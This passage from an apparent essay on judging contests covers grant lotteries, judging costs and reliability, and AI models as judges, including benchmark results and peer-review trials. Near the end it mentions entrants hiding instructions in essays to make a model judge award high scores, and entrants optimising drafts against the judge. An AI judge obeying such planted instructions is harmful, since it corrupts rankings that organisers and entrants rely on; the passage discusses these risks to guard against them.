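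Their remedy is a lottery in which an essay's chance of winning rises linearly with its average score. The organiser chooses the slope, then shifts the line up or down until the chances add up to the number of prizes. For Ann, Ben and Cara's five essays, with two prizes and a slope of 25 percentage points per point, the chances are 87.5%, 62.5%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0%. If one judge gave the bargaining essay an extra point, its chance would rise from 37.5% to about 44%. Its author would have less reason to complain about bad luck with reviewers, but the best essay would still lose one time in eight.

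Funders' evaluations so far give more evidence about who gets the money than about the quality of the work. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for the academy's small grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery in 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

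Britain's Natural Environment Research Council uses a narrower lottery, for proposals just below its highest tier. NERC (2025) found that it had a small effect on bias, often not statistically significant. The gap in success rates between white applicants and others fell from about 16 percentage points under the old schemes to 9 under the new one, but a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12, so nearly half of the apparent improvement was luck. A lottery can't undo bias in the scores that decide who enters it. NERC still considers that it saves effort, because panels no longer have to rank proposals around the cutoff.

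Drawing lots earlier may have a larger effect. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study of a German funder in which a lottery before peer review raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter. An early lottery can also spare reviewers from reading every application. An essay contest would gain less, because entrants have already written their essays.

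The most detailed results come from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants to risky research. A jury reads anonymous proposals and decides which are worth funding, and a lottery partly determines the final choice. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026) compared the programme with the fund's main one. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research*, an account of the evaluation, that 1000 Ideas awards depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty. The projects' citation results also varied more, and about a quarter of the award holders said they had missed their original aims.

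Vingre attributes the change in who won to the lottery, but the programme also differs from the main one in its anonymous review, smaller grants and stated purpose. A fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, so it can weaken a famous applicant's advantage but can't favour novel proposals. Any preference for novelty must come from the applicants or the people who select the pool. None of these evaluations has shown whether the projects chosen by lot were better or worse than those a panel would have picked.

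Close scores may become more common. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that about 5% of proposals for a European Union fellowship now fall below the quality threshold, down from about 20%. The drop coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though they may not have caused it. If AI makes every essay in a contest look competent, judges will have to rely on differences in reasoning, which are harder to score than differences in presentation.

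Prize organizers can divide the money, as the contest on automating wisdom did, but many grantmakers can't. If authors with nearly equal scores take equal shares, each gets as much as they would on average from a lottery. Grantmakers have more reason to use lotteries, because half a researcher's salary may not fund half a project. Winning a lottery is also weaker evidence of an essay's quality than readers usually assume a prize to be.

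### What it costs to judge 100 essays

Suppose a contest has 100 essays and five equal prizes, and each reading takes 30 minutes. Three judges per essay would need 150 hours in total, and eight would need 400. The table assumes a single-judge reliability of 0.2, errors that are unrelated between judges, and a fee of $100 an hour. The last column estimates how many standard deviations the five winners' true quality would be above the average entry's. With perfect judging, it would be 2.02.

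| Plan | Hours | Cost | Quality of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges for every essay | 150 | $15,000 | 1.32 |
| Four judges for every essay | 200 | $20,000 | 1.43 |
| Eight judges for every essay | 400 | $40,000 | 1.65 |
| Three for every essay, then five more for the top 20 | 200 | $20,000 | about 1.6 |

The two-stage plan works nearly as well as having eight judges score every essay and takes half the judging time, because judges spend no extra time on essays with little chance of winning. It also clearly outperforms having four judges score every essay, which takes the same amount of time. The final ranking should average all eight scores, since discarding the first three would waste information.

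Its main weakness is that the first stage can eliminate a very good essay. An essay two standard deviations above average would miss the top 20 about 27% of the time. Advancing 30 essays would reduce this to about 15% and cost another $2,500. The organiser could also let each judge save one essay from elimination, which would help unusual work that only one reader appreciates.

Even under the expensive plan, with eight judges, the choice of winners depends heavily on chance. If a second panel of eight repeated the whole contest, it would choose about 1.8 of the same five winners on average. A second panel of three would choose about one.

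Discussion and further reading draw on the same budget. If all eight judges discussed each of the 20 finalists for 15 minutes, it would take 40 hours of their combined time. The same time would allow four more readings of each finalist, which would cut the error variance of its average score by a third. Discussing only the essays on which judges differ most would cost less and focus on those most likely to have been misread.

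All these figures get worse if the judges tend to make the same errors. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight judges per essay would choose winners only 1.26 standard deviations above average. Three judges with unrelated errors would do slightly better, at 1.32, and cost $25,000 less.

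## AI models as judges of arguments

At $100 an hour, eight half-hour readings of one essay cost $400. A language model can read the same essay for a tiny fraction of that, so organisers have a reason to use one as an extra judge. Whether they should depends on how good its judgments are, which researchers mostly test by comparing its ratings with human experts' ratings.

### How a model earns a score

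Cooper and colleagues give a model a position, a critique of it and their rubric, and ask for the same kinds of scores that their experts gave. The model's argument-rating score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

A correlation doesn't measure how generous a judge is. If experts give three critiques 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and a model gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the model scores a perfect 100, even though it gave a worthless critique 0.5. This matters to an organiser who plans to reject everything below 0.5, but not to one who only wants a ranking.

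Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Another human expert would score lower, because their ratings would be noisy too. If both sets of ratings correlate at 0.85 with underlying quality, they correlate with each other at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. A model that scores 72 therefore agrees with the experts roughly as well as another expert from the same group would.

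One of the largest mistakes by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, shows how a judge can go wrong. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 overall, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any moral duties. A better critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The experts gave that critique at least 0.95. Opus 4's written reasoning on the first critique labelled the supposed error a well-known fallacy but included hardly any examination of whether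 the premise contained it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, and found that showing models rated examples made them reason more thoroughly.

### From GPT-5 to the Conceptual Reasoning Index

In September 2025 the best model was GPT-5, and its ratings were further from Emery Cooper's than her colleagues' were. On the critiques that the colleagues had also rated, GPT-5's average distance from her was 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the colleagues.

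Some of the distance between GPT-5's ratings and Cooper's came from noise in Cooper's ratings. On the 52 critiques in the validation test, GPT-5 was 0.206 from Cooper's first ratings but 0.169 from the average that the human raters reached after discussion. The humans' first ratings were closer to that average than GPT-5's were, but the average included the humans' own later ratings.

GPT-5 was much better than chance at ordering critiques of the same position. Its average penalty for ordering errors was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ordering, though some small models did no better than random. Matching the scores themselves was harder, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge who gave every critique the average score, a little over 0.3.

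More capable models generally judged arguments better. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training models to please users might damage their judgment, and safety training might make them less likely to question widely accepted ideas.

In August 2026 the researchers combined argument rating with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Argument rating makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which might check that the probability one copy of a model gives for A and B together is no higher than the probability another copy gives for A. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations in which a model predicts its own behaviour or deals with near-copies of itself.

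As of 10 August, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Its developer, Anthropic, had collaborated on the index. The estimated ceiling is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5's index of 73.6 combines its argument-rating score with its scores for consistency and decision theory questions. Models answer nearly all the decision theory questions correctly, which raises the index. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, got 98% of them right. If Opus 5 did about as well and scored between 50 and 90 for consistency, its argument-rating score was between about 60 and 74. A score of 74 would mean it matched the experts about as well as another expert does, while a score of 60 would be clearly worse.

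A high consistency score is also weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would pass the check on A and B. Cooper and colleagues mainly treat inconsistency as a warning, since a model that contradicts itself on a set of questions can't be trusted on them by default.

The index scores of leading models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If that trend continued through the autumn, models newer than Opus 5 have probably passed 73.6. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect argument-rating scores to start to level off near their ceiling around August 2027. The test would then be much less useful for comparing judges, because the remaining differences between scores would mostly reflect noise in the experts' ratings.

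### Training a model to recognise bad critiques

Experts' ratings can also be used to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes doing this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a weaker judge than the leading models. When asked to rate a critique, the model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so if 7 and 9 each have a probability of one half, the rating is 8. Training shifts these probabilities towards the expert's rating.

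The table shows what happened on one test portion of the data to critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less.

| Who wrote the critique | Critiques | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that the untrained model was influenced by the fluent, confident style of AI writing. But AI judges had helped select the AI-written critiques for the dataset, which could also explain the difference. The untrained model gave even worthless critiques by people an average of 0.62, so most of its error had nothing to do with AI authorship.

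Training improved the order in which the model ranked critiques and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. Harshness alone can't improve the ranking, though it could explain why the model stopped giving scores of 0.9.

The improvement held on reworded critiques, so it can't have come only from memorising phrases. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five test portions. Longer training seemed to help. In one portion, twelve passes through the data instead of three reduced the ranking error on translations from 0.084 to 0.055, almost the same as the error in English.

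Even after paraphrasing, a model could do well partly by recognising the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves, which are almost always strong in this dataset. A reworded critique usually keeps its structure and level of detail.

A contest would also give entrants a reason to exploit the judge. Those with access to the model could run it on their drafts and keep any change that raised the score, whether or not it improved the argument. The researchers expect a similar problem if anyone uses their judge to train other models.

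### Agreeing with one expert

Most of the critiques have only Cooper's rating, so close agreement with the ratings mainly shows that a model can predict one careful reader's judgments.

This can mislead when that reader's rating is unusual, as Cooper's 0.35 was for the critique about freedom and missing legs. If only Cooper had rated it, a model that gave it 0.70 would have scored worse for agreeing with most of the experts, and training on the rating would have pushed the model towards 0.35.

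A consistent bias would be harder to notice than one unusual rating. A rater who finds it too plausible that AI systems will seek power will rate objections to that claim slightly too low. A model trained on those ratings will learn the same bias, and its score will rise as it does. Testing the model on new critiques rated by the same person wouldn't reveal the problem. A better test would compare the model's ratings with those of several experts who disagree about AI risk, and check whether its errors favour one side.

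A model's training data may also include the expert judgments it is being compared with. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers that experts had already evaluated for The Unjournal. Those evaluations are public, so they could be in the model's training data. In the next phase, the researchers plan to use papers whose evaluations have not yet been published. Cooper and colleagues reduce this risk by sharing their dataset only on request.

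### Trials at machine learning conferences

Two large randomised trials have tested AI that helps human reviewers but doesn't make the decisions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented privately on reviewers' drafts for the ICLR 2025 conference, looking for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

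Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that the system commented on, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative than the originals. They may have preferred the revised reviews partly for their length, because these grew by an average of 80 words, and Goldberg and colleagues found that even padding raises a review's ratings.

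The trial provides little evidence about whether AI makes reviewers' verdicts more reliable. The system wasn't given the reviewers' scores and wasn't designed to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers who received comments were more likely to change their scores after hearing from the authors, but those changes could have increased or reduced agreement among reviewers.

The ICML conference tested a broader kind of help in 2026, when it received 24,661 submissions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One policy banned all use of language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

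The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were about 6% longer, and the area chairs supervising the process rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of that difference.

The trial compared rules about using AI, and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. But software for detecting AI text classified only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. Such software makes mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a model polished. If it is roughly right, though, AI use differed less between the two groups than reviewers reported, and the trial could have missed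 an effect of using AI.

Similar average scores also don't show that reviewers agreed to the same extent. If two reviewers of a paper ask the same model for help, their scores may move closer together without changing the average across papers. The trial left out ICML's 743 position papers, the submissions most like essays on AI risk, because all their reviewers had to work without language models.

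Models notice many of the same things as human reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites research in which comments by GPT-4, an older model, overlapped with human reviewers' points by 31% for papers in Nature journals and 39% for ICLR papers, about as much as two human reviewers overlapped with each other. Human reviewers often write about different aspects of a paper, so matching their level of overlap is a modest achievement. The paper also warns that models may inflate ratings when they draft whole reviews.

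Models may be more useful for finding errors. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws of this kind. An organiser could ask a model to check whether an essay on AI takeover describes other people's experiments correctly. This question has a right answer, so a person can verify anything the model finds.

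### Why twenty runs are not twenty judges

An organiser could run one model 20 times on each essay and average the scores. This removes most of the random variation between runs, but not the mistakes the model makes every time. If the model takes the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise for a good one on nearly every run, the average will still be close to 0.9.

If the errors of any two runs of a model have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 20 runs leaves 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81 of a single run's error variance. The 20 runs reduce error only as much as about 1.2 independent judges would. The trained Qwen model gives the same rating every time, so running it again adds nothing. An organiser who treated its repeated ratings as separate judges would calculate perfect reliability.

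Using models from several companies should help, but those models may also share mistakes. The AI judges that helped select critiques for Cooper and colleagues' dataset were not chosen to resemble Qwen. If Qwen overrated the worthless critiques because the selection favored ones those judges had overrated, then different models share some weaknesses.

### What a model can add to a panel

One model's ratings can still usefully supplement an expert's. Suppose the model's argument-rating score is 65. Dividing this by the ceiling of 85 gives a correlation of about 0.76 with underlying quality, compared with about 0.84 for a single expert whose reliability is 0.70. If their errors are unrelated and they rate on the same scale, averaging their ratings raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.78. Adding a second expert instead would raise it to 0.82. The model therefore provides over half the benefit of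 a second expert at almost no cost. The benefit would be smaller if the model had been trained on that expert's ratings, because the two would then share errors.

These figures are for critiques of a given text, which are much easier to judge than whole essays. An organiser could test a model on essays from an earlier contest before relying on it.

A model can also help a judge decide which scores to reconsider. Cooper reread the critiques on which she and the strongest models disagreed most. In the validation test, though, she found rereading much more useful than the models' ratings. Models better than those from 2025 might help more, but a judge with time to reread should probably do so even without a model.

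A judge who rereads only the essays where they disagree with the model can correct mistakes the model didn't make, but not mistakes they share with it. The revised scores will therefore look more like the model's than a fresh set would. Rereading a few randomly chosen essays as well would show how many errors this method misses.

Using a model to screen essays is riskier. If a contest received 200 worthless AI-written essays and the untrained Qwen model scored them as it scored the worthless critiques, 58 would get 0.9 or more. Human judges would waste time reading those essays. Wrongly rejecting an excellent essay would be worse, and the figures for worthless critiques don't show how often that happens. Entrants could also hide instructions in their essays telling the model to award a high score. ICML's organisers used hidden instructions to catch several hundred reviews that people had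 produced by giving papers to a model, against the rules.

An organiser who uses a model to screen entries should therefore have people read a random sample of the essays it rejects. If one rejected essay in ten deserved to go through, a sample of 20 would include at least one such essay 88% of the time.
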